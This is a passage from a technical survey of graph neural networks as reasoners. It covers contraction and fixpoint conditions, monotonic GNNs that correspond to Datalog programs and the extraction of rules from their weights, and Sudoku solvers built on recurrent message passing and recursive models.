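With λ = 0.5, f and g must each equal half the other, so both are 0. Every reachable node at distance d gets the value $\lambda^d$ and every unreachable node gets 0, so the readout "greater than zero" classifies every node correctly. Pflueger and colleagues therefore include the original model among the networks that can express reachability.

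This holds only in exact arithmetic and without a stopping threshold. If the run starts at zero with λ = 0.5 and stops once every state changes by less than 0.001, it ends after round 11, in which the node ten hops away receives its value of 0.00098. Nodes further away keep the value 0, so the readout classifies them as unreachable. A learned readout probably does worse, since it must distinguish 0.001 from 0 after training mostly on larger values.

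For networks with maximum aggregation, Bonet also gives a contraction condition that one can check from the weights. The largest row sum of absolute values in the matrix applied to a node's own state, plus the largest such sum in the matrix applied to the aggregate, must be below 1. A weight of 1 on the neighbours' maximum, which carries a mark undiminished, already breaks this condition. The monotone regime requires non-negative weights, convergence and non-negative initial states, and the update of an isolated node must not lower its initial state. The two regimes also differ in which logical properties a network can compute.

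### Gated graph networks drop the contraction

Li, Zemel and colleagues (2015), in *Gated Graph Sequence Neural Networks*, gave up the guarantee. Their network runs for a number of steps T that the designer sets, and trains by backpropagation through time. This takes more memory, but no constraint on the parameters remains. The update is a gated recurrent unit, a component from sequence models:

$$h_v^{t} = (1 - z_v^{t}) \odot h_v^{t-1} + z_v^{t} \odot \tilde h_v^{t}.$$

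Here $\tilde h_v^t$ is a proposed new state computed from the messages and the old state, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The gate $z_v^t$, unrelated to the z above, takes values between 0 and 1. Where the gate is near 0, the node keeps its old state, so a mark can persist.

Without the contraction, the starting states can affect the result again, so Li and colleagues used them to encode the question. To ask whether node t is reachable from node s, they start s at (1,0), t at (0,1) and all other nodes at (0,0), each padded with zeros. A weight of 1 that copies the first entry along each edge then carries the 1 from s to every node reachable from it. In an appendix, they show for a ring of nodes that a contraction would force every such weight below 1.

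Li and colleagues tested the network on bAbI, a collection of artificial question-answering tasks, after turning each story into a graph. One task, basic deduction, requires inferring facts such as "B fears H" from "B is an E" and "E fears H". They point out that a logical system would need a rule for this step, while their network has to learn the equivalent from examples. The network reached 100% accuracy with 50 training examples and fewer than 600 parameters. An LSTM, a standard sequence model, stayed at 50.3% with 950 examples and about 30,000 parameters, though it received the same facts as a string of symbols. On finding shortest paths, the network scored 100% and the LSTM 10.5%.

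All these runs used five steps, so a mark could travel at most five edges. A program-verification task used ten steps. The gated network avoids the fading, but its fixed number of steps limits how far information can travel, and its training does not ensure that the answer stays correct if it runs for more steps.

Mainstream GNNs moved further from the original by stacking a few layers, each with its own parameters. They usually have fewer than 20 layers, according to Liu and colleagues. One design reached 1,000 but took very long to train. Greater depth also makes node states more and more alike, a problem called over-smoothing.

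### Implicit networks return to the fixpoint

*Implicit Graph Neural Networks* (2020) revived the older idea, with the states Z defined as the solution of

$$Z = \phi(A Z W + U(X)),$$

where A is the adjacency matrix of the graph, W a trained matrix, U(X) a function of the node features and φ a fixed nonlinear function. The equation has exactly one solution if the largest eigenvalue of A times the largest eigenvalue of W, with all entries made non-negative, is below 1. Training keeps to a limit of this kind by projection: after each gradient step, it moves W back into the permitted set. Unlike the penalty of 2009, this is a hard constraint.

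The eigenvalue condition is weaker than requiring every round to contract by a fixed factor. On a directed graph without cycles, all eigenvalues of A are 0, so any W satisfies the condition and a mark can travel without weakening. This fits the result of Hitzler and colleagues that logic programs without circular dependencies converge from every starting point. On graphs with two-way edges, each such edge forms a cycle, so the condition does restrict W.

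Deep equilibrium models, developed outside the graph literature, also define their output as the fixpoint of one repeated layer. Like Scarselli and colleagues' method, they differentiate at that fixpoint, so their memory use is constant. *TorchDEQ* (2023), a software library for such models, includes the implicit GNN. With clipped normalisation of the weights, the library's version became much more stable and gained over four percentage points in F1 score on a node classification task.

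Later work has mostly tried to loosen the constraint. Liu and colleagues use the m-th power of the adjacency matrix so that each round reaches m hops. Influence from d hops away then decays as $\lambda^{d/m}$, which is still exponential but slower. At ten hops with λ = 0.5 and m = 2, the factor is about 0.03 instead of 0.001. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) objects more generally that restricting the weights also restricts which fixpoints the network can have.

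*Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that a simple update can have a very complicated fixpoint. For example, iterating z ← xz + 1 converges to 1/(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1. The update only multiplies and adds, yet its fixpoint rises from 2 at x = 0.5 to 100 at x = 0.99. The paper reports that trained models also become more sensitive to their inputs as they iterate, and that implicit GNNs for linear programs improve with more iterations at test time. The drawback is that x is also the contraction factor in this example, so convergence is slowest where the fixpoint is most sensitive to x.

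In *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion*, Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026) constrain the nonlinear function rather than the size of the weights. Their model, SheafDEQ, applies tanh and adds a constant above 1, which keeps all states positive. It also learns a matrix for each edge that can mix or reverse a neighbour's state before the sum. Under some regularity conditions, they prove that the update is a contraction when distance is measured as the largest difference between the logarithms of the states. The update therefore has one equilibrium, which the iteration reaches from any positive start, even when nodes use somewhat outdated messages.

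The derivation above also seems to apply to this measure, so the relative effect of a distant change should still shrink exponentially, at a rate that depends on the factor. In the experiments, SheafDEQ did better than earlier implicit networks on three tasks that require repeatedly exchanging information over long distances. It kept its accuracy through 100 iterations, while a comparison network trained for a fixed number of steps lost accuracy.

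| Network | What secures a single fixpoint | Source of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Scarselli and colleagues, linear | scaled matrices | the fixpoint |
| Scarselli and colleagues, nonlinear | a penalty, without guarantee | the fixpoint |
| Gated graph network | nothing | all T steps |
| Implicit GNN of 2020 | projection of the weights | the fixpoint |
| SheafDEQ | the nonlinear function and normalised states | all steps run in training |

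SheafDEQ thus keeps the equilibrium but gives up the memory saving that once came with it. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) instead saves memory and gives up the equilibrium. It requires no contraction, runs most rounds without storing them, and computes gradients only through the last segment. The paper finds that the loss from cutting the gradient short grows with the number of rounds that information needs to cross the graph.

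## Graph neural networks that compute the same facts as Datalog rules

Even when a trained GNN is known to settle, it is hard to tell from its weights which conclusions it will draw, as one could from a logic program's rules. In *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2026) identify a class of fairly ordinary GNNs whose weights determine a Datalog program. These networks can be trained without a template or a list of candidate rules. After training, an algorithm can, at least in principle, compute rules that derive exactly the same facts as the network on any input. The result requires that the weights not be negative, and it covers only networks that have a fixed number of layers and run once.

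### The class of networks

Any comparison between a GNN and a set of rules depends on how the facts are encoded as a graph. The *canonical encoding* represents constants (named objects) as nodes, as it did for the path network, but gives each relation its own edge colour and each property its own position in the feature vector. Decoding reverses these steps. The encoding neither adds nor loses information, so none of the reasoning can happen in preprocessing. The network does not change the edges, so here too it can derive new facts only about single objects.

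Layer ℓ computes the new state of node v as

$$v_\ell = \sigma\Big(A_\ell\, v_{\ell-1} + \sum_{c} B^c_\ell\, \mathrm{agg}_\ell\{w_{\ell-1} : v \to w \text{ has colour } c\} + b_\ell\Big).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ weights the node's own state, $B^c_\ell$ weights the aggregate over its neighbours along edges of colour c, and $b_\ell$ is a constant vector, the bias. A *monotonic max-sum GNN* is a network of this form that meets four conditions:

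- All entries of the matrices are zero or positive. The biases may be negative.
- Each layer aggregates by maximum, by sum, or by the sum of the k largest values for some fixed k.
- The activation function σ never decreases, never outputs a negative number and has no upper limit. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, qualifies. The sigmoid has an upper limit and ELU can be negative, so neither does.
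- A threshold turns each entry of the last layer into 0 or 1.

These conditions make the network monotone. Adding a fact can only raise the values that enter the first layer. Because the weights are non-negative and σ is non-decreasing, larger inputs to a layer never produce smaller outputs, and the same is true of the threshold.

### One network, one application of the rules

Let $T_N(D)$ be the facts that result from encoding a dataset D, running the network N and decoding its output. Let $T_P$ be the immediate consequence operator of a program P, which applies all its rules once. The main theorem states that for every monotonic max-sum GNN N there is a Datalog program P, computable from N, such that

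$$T_N(D) = T_P(D) \quad \text{for every dataset } D$$

over the properties and relations that N uses. D may be of any finite size and may contain objects that never occurred in training.

The body of a rule in P, drawn as a graph, is a tree that starts at the head variable x and follows edges away from it, to a depth of at most the number of layers. The body may require that children of the same variable be different objects, which allows some counting. P cannot contain the triangle rule because that rule closes a cycle. P also contains the trivial rule "E(x,y) gives E(x,y)" for each relation, because the network keeps all edges.

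All layers together correspond to *one* application of P. This may seem at odds with the path network, where each layer acted as one round of the Reached rule, but the two descriptions are compatible. Let Prev(x,y) state that y comes directly before x on the path. The two-layer network then equals one application of three rules:

*Reached(x) gives Reached(x).*

*Prev(x,y) and Reached(y) give Reached(x).*

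*Prev(x,y), Prev(y,z) and Reached(z) give Reached(x).*

On the five-node path, one application of the rules therefore stops at c, as the two layers do. No rule uses the output of another in that application, although the rules look recursive because Reached occurs in both bodies and heads. Like other fixed-depth GNNs, such a network cannot express reachability, as Tena Cucala and colleagues noted in 2023.

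Running the whole network again on its own output adds d and e. Since the network and the program agree on every dataset, running the network k times gives the same facts as applying the program k times. The threshold turns the states back into facts after each run, so if the network keeps every fact it receives, repeated runs end in the least fixpoint, as forward chaining does. Networks that repeat a layer without applying a threshold between repetitions require different logics.

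### Reading a rule back from the weights

Take three properties, one relation E and the rule

*U1(x), E(x,y) and U2(y) give U3(x).*

One layer with maximum aggregation, ReLU and an output threshold of 1 can compute it. Give weight 1 to the node's own U1 feature and weight 1 to the maximum of its neighbours' U2 features, set the bias for U3 to −1, and make everything else zero. The new U3 value of node v is then

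$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(U1(v) + \max_{v \to w} U2(w) - 1\Big),$$

where a maximum over no neighbours counts as 0.

Suppose the input is U1(a), E(a,b) and U2(b). Node a gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which reaches the threshold, so the network derives U3(a). Node b gets 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. If the edge is reversed, the input is U1(a), E(b,a) and U2(b). Node a then has no outgoing edge and gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and node b gets −1, which ReLU again turns into 0. The network derives no U3 fact, and the rule does not apply either.

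Now suppose that only the weights are known. Just two weights lead to U3, so only U1(x) and the presence of a neighbour y with U2(y) can matter. A rule body may include U1(x) or not, and it may contain nothing about y, E(x,y) alone, or E(x,y) with U2(y), which gives six candidate rules. With maximum aggregation, each candidate can be tested in one run. The test replaces the variables with different constants, feeds the body to the network as input, and checks whether the network derives the head. If it does, monotonicity guarantees that the network derives the head wherever the body holds.

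| Candidate body | Value before ReLU | Derives U3(x) |
|---|---|---|
| empty | −1 | no |
| U1(x) | 0 | no |
| E(x,y) | −1 | no |
| U1(x), E(x,y) | 0 | no |
| E(x,y), U2(y) | 0 | no |
| U1(x), E(x,y), U2(y) | 1 | yes |

Only the original rule passes. Because of the zero weights, most candidates here don't need to be checked. Ignoring the zeros, Tena Cucala and colleagues count 5,832 tree-like candidates per head for a network with one layer, one relation and three properties.

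The bias determines whether the parts combine by "and" or by "or". With a bias of 0, either U1(x) or a neighbour with U2 is enough to reach the threshold, so the same weights yield two rules. The weights need not be whole numbers, and trained weights seldom are. Weights of 0.7 and 0.6 with a bias of 0 give the original rule again, since neither reaches the threshold of 1 alone but together they make 1.3.

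Explaining a single derived fact takes much less computation than extracting a whole program. One algorithm starts at the fact, works backwards through the layers along the non-zero weights, and collects the neighbours that contributed. In a two-layer example with sum aggregation, it returns "U1(x), E(x,y) and U1(y) give U2(x)". A second algorithm looks for a shorter body by adding facts in order of estimated relevance until the rule holds for the network in general. In the example, U1(x) contributes only 0.05 to a total of 1.05, and the threshold is 0.5, so "E(x,y) and U1(y) give U2(x)" is correct without it.

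### Why unbounded sums add no power

Sum aggregation takes into account all of a node's neighbours, however many there are, whereas a Datalog rule involves a fixed number of objects. One would therefore expect sum aggregation to compute facts that Datalog rules cannot.

A layer with weight 1 on the sum of the neighbours' U2 features, a bias of −2 and a threshold of 1 gives a node U3 if at least three of its neighbours have U2. The corresponding rule derives U3(x) if E(x,yᵢ) and U2(yᵢ) hold for three different objects y₁, y₂ and y₃. Additional neighbours with U2 increase the sum but don't change the output.

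The general argument is similar. Since no weight is negative, no neighbour can pull a value back below the threshold, and it is enough to count as many neighbours as it takes to get there. Let β be the value that the argument of σ has to reach, b the smallest bias, w the smallest positive weight and ε the smallest positive value that a neighbour's feature can have. If β is greater than b, then

$$\left\lceil \frac{\beta - b}{w\,\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

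contributing neighbours suffice. In the example this is (1 + 2)/(1 · 1) = 3. The network can ignore all others, and the limit depends only on its weights, not on the graph.

The difficult part of the proof is showing that ε exists. A feature in a hidden layer can take infinitely many values across all possible graphs, and an infinite set of positive numbers may come arbitrarily close to 0. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that only finitely many of these values lie below any given bound, so there is a smallest positive one. They also give an algorithm that lists the values in increasing order. The proof relies on σ having no upper limit.

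The argument fails if weights can be negative. If a layer adds the number of neighbours with U1 and subtracts the number with U2, its output depends on which number is larger. One more neighbour can then change the output no matter how many there are already, so no finite set of rules with a fixed number of variables covers all cases.

Sums, unlike maxima, let a network count up to a fixed limit, which makes rules harder to test. Two variables in a rule may stand for the same object, and merging two neighbours into one can lower a sum but not a maximum. The test for a sum network therefore needs a separate run for every permitted way of merging variables.

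### Programs with an equivalent maximum network

If every layer of such a network aggregates by maximum, the network is equivalent to a program of tree-like rules that never require two objects to be different. Conversely, every program of such rules that includes the trivial rules that keep the edges has an equivalent network of this kind.

The construction resembles the Hölldobler–Kalinke network, but its features represent rule bodies with variables, so it needs no copy for each object. It assigns a hidden feature to every tree-like body up to the required depth. The weights are 1, and the bias is chosen so that the feature becomes 1 only when all parts of the body hold. The last layer takes the "or" of the bodies that share a head. A program of depth d requires d + 2 layers.

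For three properties, one relation and bodies of depth two, with up to four children at the root and two at each child, the upper bound on the number of features is 8²⁴, or about 5 × 10²¹. The construction covers every possible body, so a particular rule may need far fewer features, as the one-layer example shows. For networks that use sums, the exact class of programs is still unknown.

### Results on knowledge graphs

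A knowledge graph is a large collection of facts about named things, usually with many facts missing. Tena Cucala and colleagues tested how well their networks fill in missing facts on twelve benchmarks, four from each of the collections FB15K-237, NELL-995 and WN18RR. The test data may contain objects that do not occur in the training data. All facts in these benchmarks join two objects, so the canonical encoding was unsuitable. The team instead used an encoding with extra nodes for pairs of objects that already share a fact, so the networks can add relations only within those pairs.

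The networks had two layers. The comparison network was the same as the monotonic sum network except that its weights could be negative, making it a variant of the widely used relational graph convolutional network. Half of the test examples were true missing facts and half were randomly generated false ones, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, monotonic, sum (%) | Accuracy, monotonic, maximum (%) | Accuracy, unrestricted, sum (%) | Training, monotonic, sum (s) | Training, unrestricted (s) |
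|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 v1 | 74.5 | 77.5 | 70.3 | 5,693 | 1,006 |
| FB15K-237 v2 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 74.3 | 19,174 | 1,658 |
| FB15K-237 v3 | 83.2 | 78.6 | 85.6 | 32,348 | 316 |
| FB15K-237 v4 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 73.8 | 72,487 | 10,287 |
| NELL-995 v1 | 91.2 | 89.4 | 58.9 | 489 | 79 |
| NELL-995 v2 | 73.9 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 864 | 183 |
| NELL-995 v3 | 43.9 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 2,070 | 1,814 |
| NELL-995 v4 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 72.5 | 1,224 | 358 |
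| WN18RR v1 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 246 | 132 |
| WN18RR v2 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 270 | 575 |
| WN18RR v3 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 78.7 | 603 | 594 |
| WN18RR v4 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 195 | 171 |

Both monotonic networks were more accurate than the unrestricted one on ten of the twelve benchmarks. The sum network found more of the missing facts than the unrestricted network on all twelve, but its predictions were less often correct on ten. This pattern is consistent with the restriction, because a network without negative weights cannot count evidence against a fact.

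The monotonic networks clearly fail on NELL-995 v3. The sum network accepted 87.5% of the true facts, but the test data is balanced, so its precision of 46.8% implies that it also accepted over 99% of the false ones. Tena Cucala and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and both monotonic networks win by that measure on eleven benchmarks, including this one. But a model that accepts every fact would have an F1 score of 66.7% on balanced data, more than either network achieved here, so accuracy is a better measure in this case.

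The main drawback of non-negative weights was longer training. The monotonic sum network took longer to train on eleven benchmarks, and about a hundred times as long on FB15K-237 v3. Its longest run took 20 hours on a laptop.

For each benchmark, the team also picked ten facts derived by the maximum network and extracted a rule for each. Extracting all ten rules took between 10 and 21 seconds. The median number of facts in a rule body was one on every WN18RR benchmark, at most four on NELL-995, and between four and twelve on FB15K-237. Many of the short rules express symmetry, such as "if x collaborates with y, then y collaborates with x". Under another rule, an organisation that hired one of its top members also fired that person.

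Exact rules can expose overfitting. According to one extracted rule, the winner of an award was also a nominee for it if the award had some nominee and the winner had been nominated for something and had produced a film. Producing a film is plainly irrelevant to the conclusion, but the rule does not hold for the network without that condition. A method that extracts only approximate rules might have dropped the condition and hidden the overfitting. DRUM, one of the rule-learning systems in the comparison, extracts approximate rules that can derive facts its model does not and miss facts that its model derives.

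Extracting a complete program is far harder, because the number of candidate rules grows doubly exponentially with the number of layers. The team tried it only for maximum networks, with a 12-hour limit, and eight of the twelve attempts ran out of time.

| Benchmark | Extraction time (minutes) | Rules in the program |
|---|---|---|
| NELL-995 v3 | 1 | 142 |
| WN18RR v1 | 54 | 2,340 |
| WN18RR v2 | 13 | 11,843 |
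| WN18RR v4 | 55 | 5,693 |

WN18RR has few relations, which limits the number of candidates. NELL-995 v3 was quick because its threshold was so low that short rules passed the test early. The low threshold is also consistent with the network accepting almost everything. A program with 11,843 rules is hardly readable, but a computer can still check it or search it for unwanted rules.

### Predicting links with a scoring function

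Most GNNs for knowledge graphs compute a vector for each object and do not use nodes for pairs of objects. A *scoring function* takes the vectors of two objects and returns a number for each relation. The model predicts that a relation holds if its number reaches a threshold. This works for any two objects, whether or not a fact already links them. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extends the method to such models.

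The scoring function must also be monotone, meaning that the score must not fall when entries of the two vectors rise. RESCAL scores R(a,b) as $h^\top M_R\, t$, where h is the vector of a, t is the vector of b, and $M_R$ is a trained matrix for the relation. The score is monotone if $M_R$ has no negative entries. Morris and colleagues list thirteen families of scoring functions that become monotone under similar restrictions.

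Another fifteen do not allow it, including twelve based on distances. TransE, for example, uses the score $-\lVert h + r_R - t\rVert$. With one-dimensional vectors and $h = 0$, $r_R = 1$ and $t = 1$, the score is 0, the highest possible. If a new fact about the head entity raises $h$ to 1, the score falls to −1, and the prediction may disappear.

The scoring function also affects which rules a model can follow. The popular DistMult function is RESCAL with a diagonal matrix, so exchanging the two objects leaves the score unchanged. A model that uses it predicts R(b,a) whenever it predicts R(a,b), even for a relation such as "parent of".

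The test from the earlier work for whether a rule holds also applies here. Morris and colleagues also show how to compute an equivalent finite program for maximum networks with any monotone scoring function, and for networks with sums if the scoring function has the form of RESCAL with non-negative matrices. They report that making the models monotone either slightly lowered performance or improved it, depending on the benchmark, and that they could extract many sound rules.

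### The objection that most networks are not monotonic

Ordinary training produces negative weights, so the theorem does not apply to most GNNs in use or to the unrestricted network in the experiments. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to train a monotonic network instead, and the rules from that network do not explain what an unrestricted one learned from the same data.

Tena Cucala and colleagues accept this and argue that the different model is worth having. On their benchmarks it usually predicted at least as well, and they suggest that monotonicity may help by steering training towards suitable functions. Setting negative weights to zero works in training, and the many resulting zeros shorten the extracted rules. They also cite Sälzer and Lange, who showed that no general method can decide whether a GNN with sum aggregation, ReLU and weights of either sign assigns a given property to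 every object in every graph. This means that even a rule with an empty body cannot be checked in general for such GNNs, whereas a single run is enough to check it for a monotonic network.

The argument is convincing for knowledge graphs, where many useful regularities are positive rules like those the team extracted. It does not apply to tasks that have exceptions or depend on something being absent. For example, no monotonic network can express the rule "a node is a dead end if it has no outgoing edge", because adding an outgoing edge has to remove the conclusion.

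A 2024 extension covers maximum GNNs and Datalog with negation. Maximum aggregation works here because, with inputs of 0 and 1, each feature can take only finitely many values across all graphs, even if some weights are negative. A layer that gives weight 1 to a node's own U1 feature and −1 to the maximum of its neighbours' U2 features, again with a threshold of 1, computes "U1(x) gives U3(x), unless x has a neighbour with U2". The simple test for rules no longer works, because the network derives U3(a) from U1(a) alone, but the rule "U1(x) gives U3(x)" fails when a has a neighbour with U2.

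## Sudoku with recurrent relational networks and tiny recursive message passing

Sudoku takes many rounds of inference, because each digit filled in can help determine others. The grid has 81 cells, some of which already contain a digit, and each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3×3 box. In *Recurrent Relational Networks*, Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) trained a message-passing network to solve these puzzles. They gave it puzzles, their solutions and a graph of which cells constrain each other, but not the rule about digits.

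In this graph each cell is a node, with edges to and from the 20 other cells in its row, column and box. A small network turns the cell's given digit, if any, and its position into a feature vector $x_j$, which also serves as the initial state. Round t then computes

$$m_{ij}^{t} = f(h_i^{t-1}, h_j^{t-1}), \qquad m_j^{t} = \sum_{i \in N(j)} m_{ij}^{t}, \qquad h_j^{t} = g(h_j^{t-1}, x_j, m_j^{t}), \qquad o_j^{t} = r(h_j^{t}).$$

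All cells and all rounds share the trained functions f, g and r. The output $o_j^t$ holds a probability for each of the nine digits. The update receives $x_j$ in every round, so cell j's state does not have to preserve the cell's given digit. Palm and colleagues found this repeated input important for stability.

Training runs 32 rounds, compares the output with the solution y after each of them, and adds up the errors:

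$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{32} \sum_{j=1}^{81} \log o_j^{t}[y_j].$$

The solution is the same in every round, so this loss rewards a network that reaches the answer and then keeps it. Scarselli and colleagues had used a contraction penalty for that purpose. The loss also gives early rounds a direct training signal, which otherwise would have to pass back through all the later rounds and might fade. With a loss on the last round only, the network was harder to train, performed worse and did not learn to converge.

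Palm and colleagues consider the risk that a loss in every round favours greedy methods, which get stuck on an early choice. They argue that r can read the current best guess from a small part of the state while the network uses the rest to continue a longer search. This is possible in principle, but they do not test whether the trained network does it.

### How many rounds the tasks needed

The Sudoku training set had 180,000 puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits, 17 being the fewest that can determine a unique solution. The network was trained with 32 rounds of message passing. On puzzles with 17 givens, it solved 94.1% after 32 rounds and 96.6% after 64. The best hand-designed message-passing method in the comparison reached 92.5%. Puzzles with 33 givens took about 10 rounds, and a version of the network with a single round solved no puzzles.

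These were leading results among methods that gradient descent can train. Palm and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary search programs already solved any 9×9 Sudoku in a fraction of a second, but they wanted a component that could learn together with, for example, an image recogniser. When they set the row and column features to zero after training, accuracy stayed at 96.7%, so the network evidently relied on the edges rather than the positions.

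Palm and colleagues built a dataset called Pretty-CLEVR to vary the number of inference steps directly. Each scene contains eight coloured shapes, and a question asks which object lies a given number of jumps from a starting object, where each jump goes to the nearest object not yet visited. The network was trained with four rounds of message passing and gave an answer after each, so its accuracy can be compared across numbers of rounds and jumps. It generally did well when it had run at least as many rounds as the question had jumps, while the accuracy of a one-round network fell sharply beyond one jump. However, questions with six or seven jumps were easier than those with four or five, which Palm and colleagues attribute to accidental regularities in the data.

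On bAbI, the question-answering tasks on which Li and colleagues had tested their gated network, a network with three rounds of message passing solved all 20 tasks in 13 of 15 runs. Unexpectedly, its answers after the first round were almost as good, with a mean error of 0.48% against 0.46%, even though the hardest tasks require combining three facts. The network may have exploited superficial patterns, or the readout, which receives the sum of all node states, may have done the remaining steps in its own layers. Either way, a high score on bAbI is weak evidence that a network chains inferences through message passing.

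### What elimination settles, and where it stalls

Palm and colleagues use "relational reasoning" loosely and intend no parallel with relational logic, but the strategy they use to introduce their network is forward chaining. A cell that contains a 7 sends a message to the other cells in its row, column and box, which then rule out 7.

Let Is(x,d) state that cell x contains digit d, Out(x,d) that it cannot, and Peer(x,y) that x and y share a row, column or box. Two kinds of rule are enough:

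*Is(x,d) and Peer(x,y) give Out(y,d).*

*Out(x,e) for every digit e other than d gives Is(x,d).*

The second line abbreviates four Datalog rules for a 4×4 grid with 2×2 boxes and the digits 1 to 4. One of these rules is "Out(x,1), Out(x,2) and Out(x,3) give Is(x,4)". The table shows a puzzle with its four givens in bold. The other cells list the digits that remain after the first rule has run once.

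| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1** | 2, 4 | 3, 4 | 3 |
| B | 3, 4 | 4 | **2** | 1, 3 |
| C | 2, 4 | **3** | 1 | 1, 2 |
| D | 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | **4** |

Cell A4 shares a row with a 1, a box with a 2 and a column with a 4, so only 3 remains. In round 2 the second rule fills in A4, B2, C3 and D1. Round 3 removes their digits from neighbouring cells, and round 4 fills in the remaining eight cells. The rows of the solution are 1243, 3421, 4312 and 2134.

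Each derived fact concerns a single cell, so a message-passing network can store the facts as node features, and the maximum is enough to aggregate them. In one example from Palm and colleagues, the trained network starts the same way. The top row contains the givens 6 and 4, and after one round the network has removed both digits from the other cells in that row.

Elimination does not always finish. Take four cells at the corners of a rectangle, each in a different box, with these remaining candidates:

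| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Upper row | p: 1, 2 | q: 1, 3 |
| Lower row | r: 2, 3 | s: 3, 4 |

Every cell has two candidates, so neither rule applies, and forward chaining has reached its fixpoint. Guessing that s is 3 removes 3 from q and r, leaving q with only 1 and r with only 2. This eliminates both 1 and 2 from p, which then has no candidates left. The guess was wrong, so s must be 4. A longer rule could cover this pattern, but guessing requires assuming something that does not follow and later withdrawing it, which forward chaining never does.

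A fixed set of rules probably cannot solve Sudoku grids of every size without guessing. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) notes that solving generalised Sudoku is NP-hard. A fixed Datalog program reaches its fixpoint in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the grid, so if one could solve grids of every size, P would equal NP.

Puzzles with 17 givens rarely test this. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that so few digits can determine a unique solution only if there is little overlap in what they rule out, which tends to open direct routes to the solution. They therefore compiled a harder benchmark, Sudoku-Extreme, on which an efficient solver program must undo an average of 22 guesses per puzzle. Its training set has only 1,000 puzzles.

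### Training methods from recursive transformers

Wang and colleagues' own network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), does not use a Sudoku graph. Its two small transformers update each cell using all the others, which resembles message passing on a graph that links every pair of cells. One transformer updates a fast state several times while the other's slow state stays fixed. The second transformer then updates the slow state once, and the fast updates start again using the new slow state.

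Its training differs from that of the recurrent relational network in two ways. First, it sends gradients back through only the last update of each transformer. The exact gradient at a fixpoint involves

$$(I - J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + J^3 + \dots,$$

where J is the derivative of the update. The procedure of Scarselli and colleagues, z ← zJ + c, adds up this series term by term. HRM keeps only the first term, I.

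Second, HRM uses *deep supervision*. The network runs for a while, the training procedure computes the loss and updates the parameters, and the network then continues on the same puzzle from the state it had reached. This repeats up to 16 times, and a learned halting score determines when training moves on to another puzzle. No gradient passes from one supervision step to the previous one. Palm and colleagues also applied the loss repeatedly, but they sent gradients back through all 32 rounds before updating the parameters.

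Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, objected that HRM's gradient formula holds at a fixpoint, but HRM applies it after only four updates, when the states are still clearly changing. Her alternative, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), assumes no fixpoint. It applies a single two-layer network 21 times in each supervision step and backpropagates through the last seven applications. On Sudoku-Extreme, TRM solved 87.4% of test puzzles with 5 million parameters, while HRM solved 55.0% with 27 million. With HRM's shortened gradient, TRM's score fell to 56.5%. Replacing the repeated updates with a fixpoint solver slowed training and lowered accuracy, so the models' performance does not seem to come from convergence.

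*Recursive Inference Machines for Neural Reasoning* (Komisarczyk, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) shows that TRM is a special case of a framework modelled on classical inference engines. It also shows that adding a step from these engines, which reweights intermediate results, improves TRM's scores.

### The same training on a graph

Tiny Recursive Message Passing, by Salvatori and colleagues, applies these methods to a network much like the recurrent relational network. Each cell v has a clue $c_v$, a memory $h_v$ that changes in every round, and an answer state $a_v$ that changes more slowly. Leaving out a normalisation step, the main updates are

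$$h_v \leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}\Big(\Big[\bigoplus_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, m_{w \to v}),\ c_v,\ a_v\Big],\ h_v\Big), \qquad a_v \leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}_a(h_v, a_v),$$

where GRU is the gated unit from the network of Li and colleagues and M is a small trained network. After each memory update, the cell sends all its neighbours the same new message, a matrix times $h_v$. These updates run in three nested loops:

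1. The inner loop runs R rounds of message passing while the answer states stay fixed.
2. One update of the answer states completes a cycle, and the outer loop runs C cycles.
3. The training procedure then computes the loss and changes the parameters, which ends one supervision step, and the next step begins.

One Sudoku model runs 8 cycles of 12 rounds, or 96 rounds, per supervision step. Training uses up to 32 of these steps per puzzle, for a maximum of 3,072 rounds. To compute the gradient, the program stores only the last two cycles and treats the state at the start of those 24 rounds as a constant. This doesn't change the network's computation, but the gradient omits how the parameters affected the answer through earlier rounds, including through any message that took more than 24 rounds to have an effect.

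For halting, every cell has a score $q_v$ that learns to predict whether its digit is correct. The network combines them as

$$q = -\log \sum_v e^{-q_v},$$

a smooth version of the minimum, and stops when q is positive. If all 81 cells score 10, q is about 5.6 and the network stops. If one cell drops to −2, q is about −2 and the network continues. A single doubtful cell can thus keep the whole grid running. The same score also serves to choose among answers. One can run the network 64 times, add random noise to the answer states after each supervision step, and keep the answer with the highest q.

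### A lattice of remaining candidates

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) presents a second version of the network, which stores the set of digits still possible for each cell between supervision steps. These collections of sets, with one set per cell, form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two elements have a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. Here the bounds are the cell-by-cell intersection and union. At the top of the lattice, every digit is possible in every cell. A cell with no candidates indicates a contradiction.

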